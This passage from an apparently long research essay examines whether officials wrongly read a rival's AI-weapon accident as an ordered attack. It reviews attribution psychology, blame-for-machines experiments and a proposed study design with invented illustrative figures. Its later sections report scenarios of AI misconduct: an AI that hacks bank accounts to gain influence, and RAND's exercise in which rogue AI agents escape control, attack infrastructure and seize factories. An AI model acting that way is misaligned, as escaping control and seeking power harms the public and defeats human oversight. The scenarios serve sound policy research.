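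The finding has held up well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 psychological experiments with large samples from many countries. In its test of this finding, 7,197 people read an essay for or against the death penalty and learned that the writer had been told which side to argue. They still rated the writer's own support for the death penalty, on a scale from 1 to 15, at an average of 10.98 when the essay was in favor and 4.45 when it was against. The standardized difference (d), which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group, was 1.82. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. An earlier study had found a much weaker effect in Japanese students than in American ones, but *Many Labs 2* found almost the same effect in Western samples (1.81) as in others (1.84).

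Part of the effect may be reasonable inference. People who oppose the death penalty may defend it weakly, so a strong essay in its favor is some evidence that the writer supports it. Readers who found the essay more persuasive did draw stronger conclusions about the writer.

In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz, some students made up difficult quiz questions on subjects they knew well, and others tried to answer them. Observers knew about the roles, but they still rated the questioners' general knowledge at about 82 out of 100 and the contestants' at about 49. The contestants would have looked just as knowledgeable if they had asked the questions. *Intuitive Theories of Behavior* (Arkes and Kajdasz, 2011) uses the experiment to introduce what Ross called the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to underrate the influence of situations on behavior and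 overrate the influence of dispositions.

Arkes and Kajdasz explain that observers make this error because they often cannot see the circumstances that affect someone's behaviour, so they attribute it to personality. This is close to Jervis's explanation of centralization bias, but it cannot fully explain these two experiments. The experimenters had told the essay readers about the assignment, and the quiz observers knew about the roles, but both groups gave this information too little weight.

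Dispositional attribution can make a united rival look hostile, but it does not explain why the rival looks united. Jones and Harris's readers underrated the effect of an instruction from above. If B's analysts made the same mistake about one of A's fleet commanders, they would conclude that he attacked because he is aggressive, and they would underrate the chance that A's president had told him to. Centralization bias would lead them to overrate that chance. Dispositional attribution would lead them to blame A as a whole only if they already thought of A as a single actor with a character of its own.

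### Do people explain their own behaviour differently?

A second claim about attribution, easily confused with correspondence bias, is that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. Heuer relied on it in the CIA's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), the chapter of his book that also discusses centralized direction. He wrote that people see their own behaviour as "conditioned almost entirely by the situation" because they know much more about themselves.

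Bertram Malle tested the claim in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 173 published studies. Depending on how he scored the explanations, the average difference ranged from d = −0.016 to d = 0.095, which is almost nothing. Correcting for unpublished results brought the average to zero. For decades, textbooks had cited a handful of supportive studies, while many that found no difference, or the opposite one, attracted little notice.

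We therefore can't explain why B's cabinet sees a plan in A's conduct and muddle in its own by saying that people always judge themselves and others this way. Malle's result also weakens the explanation that the asymmetry comes from ignorance of the other side. One of the conditions in which the asymmetry did appear was when the actor and the observer knew each other well, where we would expect it to be weaker if ignorance were the cause.

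The main results of the essay experiment and the quiz game still hold, because they concern what observers think and do not depend on comparing observers with actors. Malle also found that the asymmetry held for bad events and reversed for good ones. People blamed circumstances more for their own failures than for other people's, but they credited themselves more for their own successes than they credited other people for theirs.

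An example in Heuer's chapter fits this pattern better than the general rule he used it to illustrate. During the peace negotiations of 1978 and 1979, Egyptians attributed their own willingness to sign a treaty to a peaceful disposition, while Israelis attributed it to Egypt's weak economy and Israel's military strength. Israelis likewise attributed their own concessions to a love of peace, while Egyptians attributed them to American pressure. Both sides explained their opponent's actions by the opponent's nature mainly when they disliked those actions. A general bias would have led them to explain all of the opponent's actions that way.

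Malle's finding does not refute Hypothesis 9, because explaining an act by the actor's character is different from thinking that someone planned it. If B's analysts conclude that the patrol boat fired because A's engineers are careless, they are explaining the strike by a lasting trait of the engineers while also concluding that nobody ordered it. Few of the studies Malle combined can show how often people mistake accidents for plans.

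### A default to intention

In *It's no accident* (2008), Evelyn Rosset examined whether people assume by default that an act was deliberate, a question closer to the patrol boat case. In the first of three studies, she showed people sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe a deliberate act or an accident. The half who had to answer quickly judged significantly more of the acts to be intentional than the others did.

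The second study removed the time pressure and did not mention accidents. When people described the same acts in their own words, they gave more intentional interpretations, even of acts that are usually accidental, such as breaking a vase. In the third study, some people judged whether 12 acts were intentional and others judged whether the acts were pleasant. The first group later remembered more of the unintentional acts. Rosset took this as a sign of extra mental work, since people would first have to think of the act as intended and then correct themselves.

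If this is right, the victim of an AI malfunction starts by assuming it was intentional and has to reason towards the correct explanation. But retests cast doubt on this. *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012) reports that people under time pressure were no more likely to call ambiguous acts intentional. They were also faster and more consistent when they judged unintentional acts, although a default to intention should make those judgments slower. In support of the default, Laurent Bègue, Rosset and colleagues (2010) gave alcohol to some of 92 men and found that the drinkers judged more acts intentional.

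Time pressure is also a doubtful way to reveal a default, because hurried people guess. Suppose unhurried readers call a broken vase intentional 10% of the time. If a third of hurried answers are coin tosses, hurried readers will call it intentional about 23% of the time, even with no leaning towards intention. To rule this out, a researcher would need to show that hurry does not also make people call obviously deliberate acts accidental. Alcohol could also produce careless answers.

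Something similar happened with a related method, in which researchers took hurried agreement with statements about purposes in nature as a sign of a hidden belief in such purposes. *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* describes two large online studies of that method. Hurried people accepted more purpose-based explanations because they accepted more false explanations in general. The usual rules for excluding participants also left different sorts of people in the hurried and unhurried groups. Rosset used different sentences, so the result doesn't refute her, but it is another reason not to rely heavily on her first study.

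Even a strong tendency to see actions as intentional would answer only part of B's question. A reader who decides that a man meant to burn the house down has not decided whether somebody told him to. Similarly, if B's cabinet ruled out an accident, it would still have to decide whether A's president, a disobedient commander or a rogue AI was responsible. The tendency may also disappear when people have a day to decide rather than a few seconds. The Soviet officers who took the Korean airliner for a spy plane had to decide much faster than the Chinese leaders who rejected the American account of the Belgrade bombing.

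### Harm as a foreseen side effect

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme. In one version, the chairman knows the programme will harm the environment, but says he doesn't care about that and only wants profit. Of those who heard this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. In another version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman again says he doesn't care. Only 23% of those who heard this version said he helped it intentionally.

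This finding has become stronger with retesting. Klein and colleagues gave the story to 7,982 people, who rated how intentional the harm or help was on a seven-point scale. The averages were 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help (d = 1.75, larger than in Knobe's own study). *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) reports that in a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional. The size of the effect varied with gender, migration background and whether the respondent held a managerial position, but not with personality.

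The chairman resembles leaders who deploy a weapon they know to be unreliable. Suppose A's ministers read a report that their boats sometimes mistake civilian ships for warships, and reply that they only care about controlling the fishing grounds. If a boat then killed nine coastguards, many people in B would probably say that A killed them intentionally, even though nobody ordered the attack. The effect might be weaker than in Knobe's story, because the chairman knew that harm would follow, while A's ministers knew only that it might.

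Philosophers disagree about whether Knobe's participants made a mistake. Knobe thinks that moral judgment is part of the ordinary idea of acting intentionally. Others think that people call the harm intentional because they want to blame the chairman, or because they assume things about his attitudes that the story leaves out. Part of the danger for B's cabinet is that ministers may misunderstand each other when they use the word "intentionally". A minister who says that A did this intentionally may mean that A's leaders are to blame for taking the risk, but a colleague may think the minister means that they gave an order.

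The effect fits Hypothesis 11, that people who suffer harm tend to think the harm was the purpose. It gives little support to Hypothesis 9, because a person with centralization bias should see a plan behind welcome acts as well as unwelcome ones, and Knobe's participants mostly denied that the helpful side effect was intended. If one of A's boats scared off pirates by accident, the participants would presumably give A's leaders little credit for it. Participants were also told that the chairman made the decision, so the experiment cannot test whether people exaggerate a leader's control.

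### Hostile attribution

Kenneth Dodge (1980) studied how boys react to harm when the intent behind it is unclear. He left 90 schoolboys, some known to be aggressive, to work on a puzzle for a prize. Each boy then learned that another boy had spoiled part of his work. A recorded voice made the damage seem malicious or accidental, or left the intent unclear. When the intent was clear, aggressive and non-aggressive boys reacted in much the same way. When it was unclear, the aggressive boys tended to react as if the damage was deliberate, and the non-aggressive boys as if it was accidental.

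Researchers call this tendency hostile attribution bias. Bram Orobio de Castro and colleagues (2002) combined 41 studies of more than 6,000 children and found a weak average correlation, 0.17, between aggressive behaviour and seeing hostile intent. If we split children into halves by aggression, and again by how much hostile intent they saw, about 55% of the more aggressive half would also be in the half that saw more hostile intent, compared with 50% by chance. Rogier Verhoef and colleagues (2019) combined 111 studies and also found the link, but its strength varied widely between studies and was greater when the children were emotionally involved in the situation. Research on adults has found a similar link, but there are fewer studies.

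These figures describe differences between people. They don't show that the average person reads ambiguous harm as deliberate, and Dodge's non-aggressive boys tended not to. Hostile attribution might help explain why two prime ministers would disagree about whether the same incident was an attack or an accident. It might also contribute to the spiral Levy described, in which a suspicious state provokes the hostility it expected.

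Like the work on side effects, this research relates to Hypothesis 11 and to Jervis's claim that states overrate each other's hostility. A boy who believes that another boy spoiled his puzzle on purpose doesn't have to ask who was in charge. If one of A's boats attacked, a suspicious minister could believe that the fleet commander hates B and still think the commander acted alone.

### Seeing a group as one mind

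Hypothesis 9 requires people to overestimate how unified a group is, and two lines of research bear directly on this. The first is about whether outsiders think a group's members are all alike.

George Quattrone and Edward Jones (1980) showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a film of a student making a simple choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people. They asked what share of students at that student's university would make the same choice. Viewers tended to generalize more from a student at the other university than from one at their own. As with the two parties in the House of Representatives, the two groups cannot both have been right that the other was more uniform.

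Brian Mullen and Li-tze Hu (1989) combined the early studies and found that people see other groups as only slightly more uniform than their own. Jennifer Boldry and colleagues (2007) combined a larger number and found that the result depended on how researchers measured it. Asking how similar the members are to each other gives a different answer from asking how widely they vary on some trait.

Believing that people are alike is also different from believing that they are coordinated. If B's cabinet thought that all of A's naval officers were equally hot-headed, it might more readily believe that one of them had attacked without orders. This bias is small, and by itself it could make B either more or less likely to conclude that an attack was ordered.

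The second line of research is about how far people see a group as a single thing with a mind. Brian Lickel and colleagues (2000) asked people in the United States and Poland to rate 40 groups, from families to people waiting at a bus stop. They rated the groups whose members interacted most as most like a unit. The members of a government or a navy visibly work together, so either should seem much more like a unit than a nationality does.

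Waytz and Young, in *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off*, found that the more people credited a group with a mind of its own, the less mind they credited to its members. Jervis complained of something very similar. An analyst who writes that "A wants to close the fishing grounds" treats the state as having a mind, and may stop asking what the president, the admiral and the technician each wanted. This does no harm if A's government did decide to strike, but it leads to a mistake if one of those people caused the strike without such a decision.

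Knobe's result extends to groups. Michael and Szigeti (2019), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, found that people were readier to say that a group intended a bad side effect than a good one. This remained true when the question was about the group itself rather than each of its members. So people are willing to say that a group intended something without thinking that every member did, and governments often talk about each other this way.

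How readily people do this seems to depend partly on culture. Tanya Menon, Michael Morris and colleagues (1999) compared American and Japanese newspaper coverage of scandals in which a trader had lost a fortune through unauthorized deals. American newspapers wrote more about the trader, while Japanese newspapers wrote more about the organization. These cases resemble an unordered attack in that a subordinate did serious damage without his superiors' approval. If the difference carries over to military incidents, an American cabinet might be quicker to suspect a rogue officer than a Japanese one. But newspapers may blame an organization for poor supervision without believing that it ordered the deals.

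Seeing a group as one mind fits Jervis's claim about unity better than the other mechanisms do. It concerns groups, directs attention away from their internal divisions, and does not depend on dislike, so an observer could make the same mistake about an ally. However, the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for correspondence bias or the side-effect finding. Waytz and Young studied how much mind people attribute to groups, but researchers can't easily say how much mind a company or a navy has. To show a bias, they would need to find that observers consistently overestimate how coordinated a group is when its actual coordination is known.

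The claim that people see an adversary's actions as planned needs further support, because even a united group can have accidents. Heuer thought that people look for coherent stories, and that a plan makes a better story than a blunder. Spellman (2011), in *Individual Reasoning*, likewise describes people as keen to find patterns, including ones that are not real.

Scientific training does not seem to prevent this. Heuer's chapter cites a study of research psychologists who got results they had not expected. They rarely attributed these results to chance variation in the sample, and instead found causes that seemed more convincing. The same chapter describes paleobiologists who simulated the evolution of species with random numbers and got patterns similar to those they had been trying to explain in nature. An analyst who links the threat, the jamming and the missile strike may also be finding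 a pattern in chance events, and could probably find one in an uneventful week too.

These examples support Hypothesis 9 because a search for coherence should affect how people see friends and rivals alike. But they involve different tasks, and nobody has combined them into an estimate of how strongly people favor a plan over an accident when explaining a state's actions. The mechanisms with the largest and most reliable effects fit Hypothesis 9 least well.

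### From students to officials

Cabinet ministers differ from students in age, experience and responsibility. To test how much this matters, Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups usually responded in similar ways, and Kertzer concluded that political scientists had exaggerated the gap. It is therefore reasonable to expect officials to show the same biases in an experiment, but experiments leave out the staff, intelligence reports and danger of a real crisis.

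If the bias comes from ignorance, expertise should reduce it. In his chapter, Heuer uses the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as an example. He expected policymakers who were not Soviet experts to be more inclined to blame the invasion on Soviet expansionism than specialists who understood the pressures on Moscow would be, but he gave no data.

He also described how experts can adopt the outlook of the country they study. When Soviet and Chinese forces clashed on their border in 1969, the CIA's Soviet specialists thought the Chinese were being provocative, while its China specialists thought the Chinese were reacting to Soviet arrogance. B's specialists on A might know that A's navy often ignores its foreign ministry, but they might also be too ready to believe A's story about the software.

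Spellman reports that most known errors of reasoning appear in experts as well as novices. She also writes that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agree that expert intuition is reliable only when the environment is predictable and the expert has had repeated practice with feedback. Judging whether a rival ordered an attack meets neither condition. Such attacks are rare, so officials get little practice at distinguishing malfunctions from orders, and the truth may take thirty years to come out, by which time those officials have retired.

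Forecasting gives a rough idea of what experts can do. Arkes and Kajdasz describe Philip Tetlock's study of 284 professionals who predicted political events over several years. Their stated confidence was off by about 15 percentage points on average, and they did worse than simple rules such as assuming that an event will occur as often as it has in the past. Canadian intelligence analysts did far better on questions about the Middle East and Africa. Arkes and Kajdasz suggest that this was because the analysts had been thinking about those questions for a long time and colleagues and superiors checked their work. But anyone could check these predictions within a year, while it may never be possible to check a judgment about A's president.

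Having to justify a judgment can reduce correspondence bias. Tetlock (1985) gave people essays for or against affirmative action and told some of them that the writer had had no choice of side. Readers took proper account of this if they knew beforehand that they would have to explain their impressions, but not if they learned it only after finishing the essay. If the same is true of analysts, B should tell them before the first reports arrive that they will have to defend their conclusions. The audience matters, however. Tetlock's readers did not know what their questioners wanted to hear, whereas B's ministers know what the public wants to hear after it has just lost nine coastguards.

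Staff and time should weaken any bias that depends on snap judgments, but officials in a crisis have many other things to think about. Arkes and Kajdasz cite an experiment in which people watched a conversation between a doctor and a hairdresser while trying to remember a number. Those remembering eight digits relied more on stereotypes of the two occupations than those remembering two. A defence minister who is moving ships, calling allies and preparing a statement may similarly rely on the usual picture of A.

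Secrecy changes the problem more than time pressure does. Jones and Harris's readers heard about the assignment from the experimenters, who had no obvious motive to excuse the writer, so they had little reason to doubt it. B's cabinet learns about the software fault only from A, which would have a motive to invent one. If B discounts the explanation, it may be reasoning correctly about an unreliable source and not showing correspondence bias. Even if A is innocent, it may withhold the boat's logs because they would reveal how its targeting system works. Ministers in B can therefore be less biased than the students in these experiments and still be wrong more often.

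Rivalry and fear probably make people more likely to see hostile intent. Verhoef and colleagues found the strongest link between aggression and hostile attribution in children who were emotionally involved, as a cabinet expecting a second strike would be. Applying a finding about children to ministers requires considerable caution, though. Fear of war can also make leaders delay, as it did when Kennedy put off the attack on the missile site in Cuba.

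## Experiments on harm done by foreign states and by machines

Experiments about international incidents resemble the patrol boat case more than essays about Castro do, because participants read about an attack and choose how their country should respond. Researchers can also vary the cause of an attack while keeping the damage the same, which historians cannot do. But most of these experiments measure support for retaliation, and people can want to retaliate without believing that the rival's leaders ordered the attack.

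### What makes people want to retaliate

The political scientists Leal and Musgrave asked people to choose a response to different kinds of cyberattacks. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) reports that people chose harsher retaliation as the harm increased. They responded most harshly to attacks that killed people, though they responded to billions of dollars of economic damage about as harshly as to several deaths. The reason given for an attack mattered less than the fact that it had happened.

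Deaths also mattered in two other experiments. Kreps and Das (2017) found that Americans were far more willing to answer a cyberattack with airstrikes if it had killed Americans. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed television news reports of cyber or conventional terrorist attacks to 2,028 people in several countries. Among the cyberattacks, only lethal ones produced strong support for retaliation, and anger explained this link more than anxiety or a sense of threat did.

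The stated cause does matter in some experiments. Inkstick's *Deep dive do civilian deaths reduce support for the Pentagon* covers a dissertation by Roblin, who ran six survey experiments that described civilian deaths as intentional, foreseeable or accidental. Support for the use of force fell as the deaths became less accidental. But participants were deciding whether to support a military operation, not judging an attack on their own country, and they had no reason to doubt the stated cause.

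In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin varied the means and effects of an attack, how certain people could be about who was responsible, and when they found out. They argue that certainty and timing, which they together call covertness, affect support for retaliation more than the type of weapon or the damage does. If they are right, doubt about which state attacked can reduce support for retaliation even when the damage is severe. Doubt about whether a known attacker's leaders gave the order might have the same effect, but none of these experiments isolates that kind of doubt.

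### Whether groups correct the error

Cabinets decide together, so colleagues might talk a minister out of a hasty conclusion. Kertzer, Marcus Holmes and colleagues tested this idea in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022). They ran three large group experiments, each on a different hawkish bias, meaning an error of judgment that makes people more willing to fight. The three biases were assuming that others' harmful acts are deliberate (intentionality bias), gambling to avoid a loss, and thinking less of an offer because a rival made it (reactive devaluation).

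Groups were as biased as individuals. It made no significant difference whether a group had a leader or its members decided as equals, and diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones.

Intentionality bias would make B's ministers too quick to rule out an accident, though not necessarily too quick to blame A's president. Reactive devaluation would make them undervalue an offer from A to hand over the boat's logs. Discussion alone probably won't correct either error, but it could still help ministers share what they know. If the defence minister has seen the radar tracks and the foreign minister knows that A's navy often ignores its diplomats, a meeting can bring these facts together even if everyone remains as biased as before.

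### A fatal accident with a rival's AI

*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports the experiment closest to the patrol boat case. It surveyed US national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops, and varied whether the weapon used AI or involved only human operators. The experts thought the accident deserved more retaliation when AI was involved.

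This result is the opposite of what we would expect if a machine's involvement made harm seem more innocent and people retaliated less for innocent harm. But the scenario called the event an accident, so the experts' answers are not evidence that they suspected someone had ordered it. Some may have doubted that it was an accident. Others may have thought the rival's leaders were reckless to use such a weapon at all.

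There is also a practical reason to respond more firmly to a software error than to a human one. A government can dismiss people who launch a missile by mistake, as India did after the BrahMos launch, but a software flaw may affect every other weapon that runs the same software. In A's case that could mean 99 more patrol boats, and a threat may be the quickest way to get A to return them all to port.

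To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask each expert how likely it was that the rival's leaders had ordered the attack. If experts wanted more retaliation when the attack came from an AI weapon but did not think an order was more likely, centralization bias could not explain the difference.

AI on the victim's own side seems to make people more cautious. In their other experiment, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had. Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School describes two large simulations in which Christopher Whyte compared crises with no AI, with AI as an aid and with AI in charge. When AI was in charge, the military and policy professionals who took part hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. B's ministers might therefore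 want harsh retaliation for an error by A's AI, but hesitate if their own AI recommended it.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, studied attacks in which the victim, not the attacker, was using the machine. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after Katunia, a fictional country, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a drone, and three that it had a crew of four, all of whom died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

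None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three teams that had lost a crew did. The sample is small, but if the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew.

The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force. They joked about the loss, and one player suggested sending Katunia a bill. An army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers, who also favoured milder retaliation for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. They did so even when the aircraft's pilot had been rescued, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

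Lin-Greenberg's players were relaxed about losing a machine of their own, but B has lost nine people in the attack by A's uncrewed boat. Its position is much closer to that of the three teams that chose strikes, so the players' reaction is no reason to expect B to be lenient.

The wargames are a better guide to how A would react if B sank the boat in return. A would lose a machine but no sailors, so B could retaliate this way with less risk of a wider war. But in another wargame, Lin-Greenberg also found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation, so restraint after losing a machine could lead to more attacks on uncrewed boats and aircraft.

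In the remarks Lin-Greenberg quotes, no player suggests that a Katunian officer had fired without orders, although his article mentions the Soviet officers who shot down a U-2 over Cuba without orders. The players talked, as people with a centralization bias would, about what "they" had done and how to stop "them" from doing it again. However, the players' task was to plan a response, and nothing in the scenario hinted at disobedience. Asking teams to first estimate the chance that Katunia's government had ordered the attack would show whether they were certain of it or had not thought about it.

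### Blame and outrage when machines do harm

Psychologists have mostly studied machine errors in civilian life. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and they were less likely to hold the company responsible. They reacted more mildly because they thought an algorithm was less likely to be motivated by prejudice.

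Other reactions to machines have been much harsher. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, mention people who attacked self-driving cars after one had killed a pedestrian. César Hidalgo and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these reactions in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021). They gave Americans dozens of scenarios and found that people judged humans more by their intentions and machines more by the outcome. People also tended to judge machines more harshly than humans when the harm was physical, and less harshly when the problem was unfairness.

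If this pattern holds for weapons, it would explain why Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts were unforgiving. B's public might accept that the boat had no hostile motive and still be just as angry about the nine deaths.

A machine can also protect its operators from blame. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of the US public. When a mistake killed civilians, participants blamed the drone operator less if the machine was more autonomous. But participants may have shifted this blame to the commanders who deployed the system, so we can't infer from this result whether A's president would benefit. Participants also knew that the deaths were a mistake.

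Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had about 160 people judge a user whose AI system had hacked bank accounts. Participants read different versions of the story and rated blame from 0 to 100. In one version, the user ordered the hacking. In another, the user only asked the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack. Similarly, a patrol fleet's AI might sink a ship when told to keep foreigners out of the fishing grounds. In the last version, the AI decided by itself to seek money because money would give it influence.

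| What the user told the AI to do | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The user's blame fell by 37 points when the AI chose the method, but hardly changed further when the AI also chose the goal. If B's public reacted the same way, A's leaders could escape much of the blame by persuading that public that the AI had decided to attack. They would still bear some blame, even if they had given the AI no instructions about foreign ships.

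These participants knew exactly who had decided what, so the experiment cannot show what people conclude when they have to guess. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI that carried it out (82 against 62). In an earlier study by Cheung and colleagues (2024), in which one person instructed another, participants generally saw the person who carried out the instruction as the cause. Carro and Lagnado think the difference may arise because people saw the AI as a tool under its user's control. This suggests that when people have to guess who decided what, their guess might depend on whether they see the AI as a tool.

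This could strengthen or weaken centralization bias. If B's ministers think of the boat as a tool, they may attribute its actions to A's president more readily than they would a human captain's. If they think of it as an agent that makes choices, they may attribute the actions to the boat itself and never consider the president's role.

In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI. Participants saw the developer as a major cause too, and attributed less of the harm to the user but no less to the AI. B might similarly shift some responsibility from A's president to the firm that wrote the boat's software.

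A may also fail to calm B by explaining the error. In three studies with 1,153 people in total, Lima and colleagues examined blame for AI systems that make important decisions about people. A simple explanation from the system did not change how much people blamed it, its developers or its users, though an openly discriminatory explanation made them blame the developers and users more. By analogy, B might see from the boat's logs that the software had mistaken the coastguard ship for a warship, accept that nobody had ordered the strike, and still blame A's leaders as much as before.

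### How familiarity with AI changes reliance on it

Whether B's ministers believe that a malfunction occurred may depend on how reliable they think such software is. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an algorithm or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to take its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

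Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The academy teaches its cadets about AI, but this training may not be the cause, because the cadets also differ from the public in having chosen a military career.

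Both studies measured how much people relied on advice from their own side, not what they believed about a rival's weapon. Still, a minister who knows a little about AI and overrates it might find it hard to believe that A's boat could mistake a coastguard ship for a warship.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have asked people to judge whether an ambiguous attack by a rival's AI was ordered. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg came closest, but they described the event as an accident. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes crisis games the center ran in 2023. The games varied what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI, which concerns the rival's capabilities rather than whether it ordered an attack. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries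 about their support for military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, but the survey did not ask people to judge who was behind an attack.

Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty. Every participant would read that a rival's patrol boat had killed nine coastguards, and that the rival's leaders had ordered 50 of the last 100 attacks by such boats. Half of the participants would read that the boat had a human crew, so an unordered attack would mean disobedience or human error. The other half would read that AI controlled the boat, so an unordered attack would mean a malfunction or rogue AI. Because both groups would see the same numbers, any difference in their beliefs about whether the leaders ordered the attack would have to come from whether a crew or AI controlled the boat.

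Each participant would then receive one clue. Some would get a clue that is three times as common in unordered attacks, and others would get one that is three times as common in ordered attacks. By Bayes' rule, the first clue should make participants 75% sure that the attack was unordered, and the second should make them 75% sure that it was ordered. The results might look like this:

| Who controlled the boat | Average belief in "unordered" after the first clue | Average belief in "ordered" after the second clue |
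|---|---|---|
| Correct answer for both | 75% | 75% |
| Human crew | 60% | 75% |
| AI | 70% | 75% |

In these invented results, participants respond fully to signs of an order and too little to signs that there was none, as Hypothesis 9 predicts. The bias is also weaker for AI than for people, but it would be stronger for AI if the AI group averaged only 50% after the first clue. To rule out simple distrust, some participants should also read about a rescue or about an ally's boat.

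Participants should first state the chance that the leaders ordered the attack, then say whether anyone intended the harm, and only then choose a response. If they chose retaliation first, they might adjust their belief to justify it. The researchers could also draw the true cause at random according to the stated odds and pay participants so that honest estimates earn the most on average, which would give people a reason to report what they believe rather than what sounds tough.

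The experiment should test rogue AI separately. Suppose participants learn that out of 100 attacks by AI boats, leaders ordered 60, malfunctions caused 30 and rogue AI caused 10. They then learn that in one attack several boats struck together, which happens in half of ordered attacks, half of rogue AI attacks and 2% of malfunctions. Their estimate of the chance that leaders ordered this attack should rise from 60% to 84%, and their estimate for rogue AI from 10% to 14%. An order should remain six times as likely as rogue AI, so participants who raise that ratio are wrongly treating coordination as evidence for an order over rogue AI.

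B's cabinet would have no such figures, so another group of participants should receive none either. They would estimate how often AI boats attack without orders and how common the clue is in each kind of attack, and the researchers would calculate how likely those estimates make it that the attack was ordered. A participant who blames the leaders because they think AI boats almost never malfunction may know little about boats but be reasoning well. If participants are more confident that the attack was ordered than their own estimates justify, they are biased, and the researchers can show this without knowing the true base rate.

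If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Recruiting that many members of the public would be easy, but officials are harder to recruit. With 158 officers, the number Lin-Greenberg surveyed, split into two groups, researchers would have about a 70% chance of detecting such a difference. The best use of the officers would be to give all of them the clue that points away from an order and to tell half that the boat had a crew and half that AI controlled it.

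## Simulated crises with officials and with AI models

In spring 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, began running simulations in which groups of officials and analysts advised the US president on an attack of unknown origin. The suspects included China and rogue AI. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a simulation in which AI models led both sides of a nuclear crisis and sometimes escalated by accident. Both projects put players in roughly the position of State B's cabinet, though neither was designed to test Hypothesis 9.

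### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, they heard about a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

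In every run the players debated who was responsible for the attack, and one of their main questions was whether China was involved. If China had done it, they would treat it as an act of war and move quickly to stop China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they would want China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time.

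The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. An invented example shows when such measures would be the best choice. Suppose that only China or a rogue AI could have carried out the attack, and that each response would do the following harm, on a scale from 0 to 10:

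| Response | Harm if China ordered the attack | Harm if rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilize against China | 2 | 10 |
| Work with China | 10 | 2 |
| Only defend networks | 5 | 5 |

If the two explanations are equally likely, defending networks is the best response, because mobilizing and working with China each have an expected harm of 6 and defending has a lower one. Mobilizing becomes the best response once the chance that China ordered the attack exceeds 62.5%. A bias that raised the players' estimate from 50% to 70% would therefore be enough to make them confront a country whose help they might need.

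"Chinese involvement" could also mean either that Beijing ordered the attack or that the agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory without such an order. In the second case, China would be the source of the attack and perhaps also the most useful partner in stopping it. The players seem to have noticed the difference, since they wanted a reliable way to find out who owned the agents and a way to tell whether an attack was accidental or intentional.

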